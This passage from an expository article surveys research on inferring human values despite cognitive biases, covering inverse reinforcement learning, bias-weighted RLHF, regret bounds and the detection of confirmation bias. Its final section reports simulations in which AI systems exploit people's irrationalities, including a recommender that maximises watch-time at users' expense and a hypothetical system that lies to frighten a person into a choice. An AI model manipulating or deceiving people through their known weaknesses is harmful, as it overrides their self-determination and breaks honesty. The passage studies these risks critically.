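| The person plans perfectly | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Noisy rationality | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Goals known in some tasks, planner learned from those | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal, planner adjusted to fit | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Nothing about competence, planner learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

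A learner that assumed perfect planning recovered only 8.5% of the reward when the person made random errors, because it treated every error as evidence of what she wanted. The two learners that started with some information about goals or competence did well in both cases.

The learner in the last row recovered almost nothing but predicted behavior best. On new grids it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started by assuming near-optimal planning. As Armstrong and Mindermann proved in theory, a value learner can predict a person well and still be wrong about what she wants.

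Learning the planner also made the results less precise. When the person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation that assumed so recovered 98.1% of the reward, about ten points more than the learned planners. The same calculation recovered between 87% and 99% for the five biased people who made no random errors, even though its assumption was wrong for all of them. Shah and colleagues suggest that such people usually reach the best square eventually, and a perfect planner needs no other information. For two of the people with random errors, though, the exact calculation recovered less than 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that value learners will need a middle way between fixed assumptions about bias and learning everything from data.

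A learner that knows a person's goals in some tasks can grade her reasoning there by comparing what she did with the best she could have done. To extend that grade to other tasks, it must assume she has the same biases in them, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. A learner that instead starts by assuming she is close to optimal gives her a high grade at the outset and lowers it only as far as needed to explain her behavior. If her biases are large, that grade may be too high.

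### Should a machine decide which answers to trust?

Developers who fit a reward function to people's choices between chatbot answers usually assume noisy rationality with the same β, or reliability, for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead asked a language model how likely it was that each choice reflected a well-known bias, and reduced β accordingly:

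β = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (D − θ)))

D is the language model's estimate of the probability of bias, θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with an estimated 10% probability of bias has a β of 0.98, while one with an estimated 90% probability has a β of 0.02.

The test used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.8% after the usual training, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. With the values above, three biased choices have a combined weight of about 0.06, compared with 0.98 for the one unbiased choice, so the unbiased answer prevails even though raters chose it less often. Changing β by the same amount for every choice didn't help, since that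 only changes the units of the reward.

The benefit depended on how well the language model that served as judge recognized each bias. The chatbot improved by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge identified over 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where the judge did little better than guessing. The judge was a small model from 2023, so a newer one would probably do better. But Horter and colleagues counted its verdicts as right when they matched the dataset's labels, and used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse its verdicts where it was consistently wrong. The normative assumptions therefore came from whoever wrote the labels.

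A low β means that a choice resembles a textbook error, and some textbook errors are mistakes under almost any goals. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned about discrimination. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Other errors are harder to identify without knowing what a person wants. Someone who continues with a failing project may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or she may have promised a colleague that she would finish it.

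Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated choices risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is persuasive for the Linda problem, but less so for rules about gambles, which many people reject even after hearing them explained. The paper's figures also don't show whether language models judge mistakes as people do. Testing that would require showing people and models the same behavior and comparing their explanations, as Evans and colleagues did with their program.

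### Limiting how wrong people can be

A value learner can also assume a limit on how much people lose through their mistakes, without specifying what the mistakes are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) collect behavior from several imperfect people with the same goals. They set a maximum for each person's loss, called regret, and keep every reward function under which no one exceeds their limit.

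For example, suppose two foragers in the first forest share a value of w, the harm of one poisoning measured in meals. One uses strategy C, and the observer assumes that she loses at most 50 points compared with the better of B and C. B would give her 255 − 10w more points than C, so w must be at least 20.5. The other uses B, and the observer assumes that she loses at most 100 points. C would give her 10w − 255 more points than B, so w can't be above 35.5. The observer can therefore place w between 20.5 and 35.5 without assuming that either forager chose the better strategy.

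This avoids a weakness of noisy rationality, under which common behavior is a sign of what people want. Kim and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each person knew only one. Almost everyone walked past any given shortcut, so a standard method that assumes noisy rationality learned little about the shortcuts' value. Under the reward function it inferred, the truly best routes scored below the apparent best by 0.564 with one person's data and 0.550 with 20 people's. With Kim and colleagues' method, the gap fell from 0.389 with one person's data to 0.043 with 20 people's.

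In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated five people who each knew how to use only one of five arithmetic tools. They used examples from these people to train a language model to score answers. On average, the model scored a fully correct answer above a slightly flawed one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method. Scoring every answer equally would have given 50%.

The limits on regret exclude far fewer reward functions than they seem to. A reward function that values everything equally satisfies all of them, because every choice is equally good under it. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer reward functions under which the people in their data do much better than some baseline, such as acting at random, which is another assumption about competence.

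In this method, the observer assumes a grade for the forager's reasoning, here a loss of at most 50 points. If w is really 5, the first forager loses 205 points by using C, so the assumption is false and the observer's range for w excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues suggest that users who don't know the limits start with generous ones and tighten them gradually while checking the results. A generous limit is less likely to exclude the true value, but it leaves more goals possible, and the observer learns less about how well anyone reasons.

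### People who are still learning

An observer can assume that a person's mistakes diminish with experience, instead of assuming a limit on them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* showed that this assumption alone lets the observer identify only the person's favorite action. For example, a child who always takes the cupcake may hate crickets or like them just as much as cupcakes.

Even so, an observer can serve her fairly well by giving her whatever she chose last time. The paper proves that if each choice is worth between 0 and 1, his total loss will be at most one point more than hers, because he repeats her mistakes one step later and stops when she does.

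He can learn more by assuming that she becomes noisily rational as her knowledge improves. He takes the share of choices in which she picked each food and computes

estimated value = (ln(share) − average of ln(share) over all the foods) / β

If she has picked the cupcake 80% of the time, the cricket 20%, and β is 1, the estimates are 0.693 and −0.693. The difference is 1.386, the same as for the two lunches in the cafeteria. Her early mistakes distort the shares less as she makes more choices. If she learns at a typical rate, 100 times as many choices make his average error roughly ten times smaller. He can then calculate how much value she lost through her early mistakes. The accuracy of this grade depends on his value for β and his assumption that she eventually learned what she liked.

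### Can an experiment expose a bias?

That last assumption fails for people who misread their own experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer could detect such a person. In its simulation, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and updates her beliefs after each result. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

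In the simplest kind of bias, a diner perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever she expects. Suppose she gets a good meal 60% of the time at restaurant A and 40% at B. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.3, she seems to get a good meal 66% of the time at A (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 54% at B. She therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased diner whose real chances are 66% and 54%. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer cannot distinguish the two diners by their choices, however many the observer sees. Computer programs that tried to do so in simulations were right 50% of the time.

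This bias only slows the diner's learning, because A still seems better to her. But if u is 0.3 and v is 0.9, A seems good 54% of the time and B 66%, so she learns to prefer the worse restaurant. An observer who sees only her choices might conclude that B is better. He can avoid this mistake if he can find out how good the meals were, just as the forager's observer could check how many mushrooms were poisonous.

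Biechy and colleagues also modeled confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. In one version, a diner who expects good meals half the time recognizes only a quarter of bad meals as bad, and a diner who expects good meals 90% of the time recognizes only 1%. A biased diner can become permanently attached to the worse restaurant. After 1,000 choices in one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

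An observer can expose this bias by arranging for a restaurant the diner likes to serve her one bad meal after another. An unbiased diner soon goes elsewhere, but one with a strong confirmation bias keeps coming back. Biechy and colleagues proved that, if the bias is strong enough, enough bad meals will separate the two with as little error as the observer wants. In simulations, the two groups were 90% distinguishable after 16 meals. A gentler method, in which the observer waited for diners to choose the restaurant themselves, took 27 rounds but gave unbiased diners about 40% fewer bad meals.

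The biased diners in that test were extreme. With the settings Biechy and colleagues used, someone who expected a good meal five times out of six would recognize only about one bad meal in 3,600. Weaker biases were harder to detect. The method also fails for a diner with the simpler bias who misses some good meals but never mistakes a bad one for good, because she recognizes every bad meal the observer arranges, as an unbiased diner would. Biechy and colleagues haven't shown whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias, so their results don't prove that intervention is necessary to detect it.

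Even with these interventions, the observer must assume something about the diners' goals to judge their reasoning. The interventions work because the observer considers only two kinds of diner, both of whom want good meals. If a third kind kept coming back because she liked the owner, the observer would call her biased. Biechy and colleagues accept that real people also have habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals, and that someone who persists may be right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers interventions, because it assumes that the value learner knows what a person would do in every situation, including one where every meal is bad. An intervention can reveal more of a person's policy, but separating that policy into goals and mistakes still requires an assumption. Assuming that diners want good meals is modest, since most people who go to a restaurant do.

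Biechy and colleagues also used language models as observers. The best result was 0.92, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every biased user above every unbiased one. The models were less accurate when asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate results to test people without their consent.

### Learning people's weaknesses before their values

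A value learner that separates a person's goals from her mistakes also learns how she can be misled. Even a system designed to help her might use this knowledge against her wishes. Suppose it correctly infers that w is 5 and that she loses 205 points by using C. Using accurate figures to persuade her to switch to B and telling a lie to frighten her into it would then be equally good by her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say a system overrides a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where her behavior leads to high regret. The lie reduces her regret, so by this definition it doesn't override her goals. They note that their model doesn't yet include self-determination, and warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

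The danger is greater if the system has a different goal. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a website that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day and tries to get her to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that can match her preferences, such as its genre, and five that can exploit her irrational tendencies, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes it is

e^(−(mismatch with preferences)² − (mismatch with weaknesses)²)

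A video's value to a viewer, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100 × (mismatch with her preferences)². Suppose one video has squared mismatches of 0.05 with her preferences and 0.7 with her weaknesses, so she has a 47% chance of finishing it and it is worth 5 to her. Another has squared mismatches of 0.15 and 0.1, so she has a 78% chance of finishing it, but it is worth −5. A system that recommends the video she is most likely to finish will choose the second.

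In a simulation of 150 users, a system that had information about both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish an average of 77% of its videos, each worth about −2.4 to them. A system that always recommended the video they would value most got them to finish only 46%, but its videos were worth about 3 each. Systems that started with information about only preferences or only weaknesses were equally successful at getting people to watch. However, the one that started with weaknesses did the most harm at first, and the one that started with preferences did the least.

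Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values. To achieve its goals, a system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they value, while one that knows only their irrationalities has to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and using them to deduce values from behavior.

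The simulation supports the warning about early harm, but learning values first only delayed the damage. The systems gradually learned whatever they were missing by observing which videos people finished, and they all moved toward the same average of −2.4. The lasting difference came from the system's goal. Gorman and Armstrong also specified in advance which features were preferences and which were weaknesses, but a real value learner would have to find this out. Shah and colleagues' most accurate method on average separates the two in the order that Gorman and Armstrong warn against, first learning how people plan, including their biases, and then inferring what they want in new tasks.
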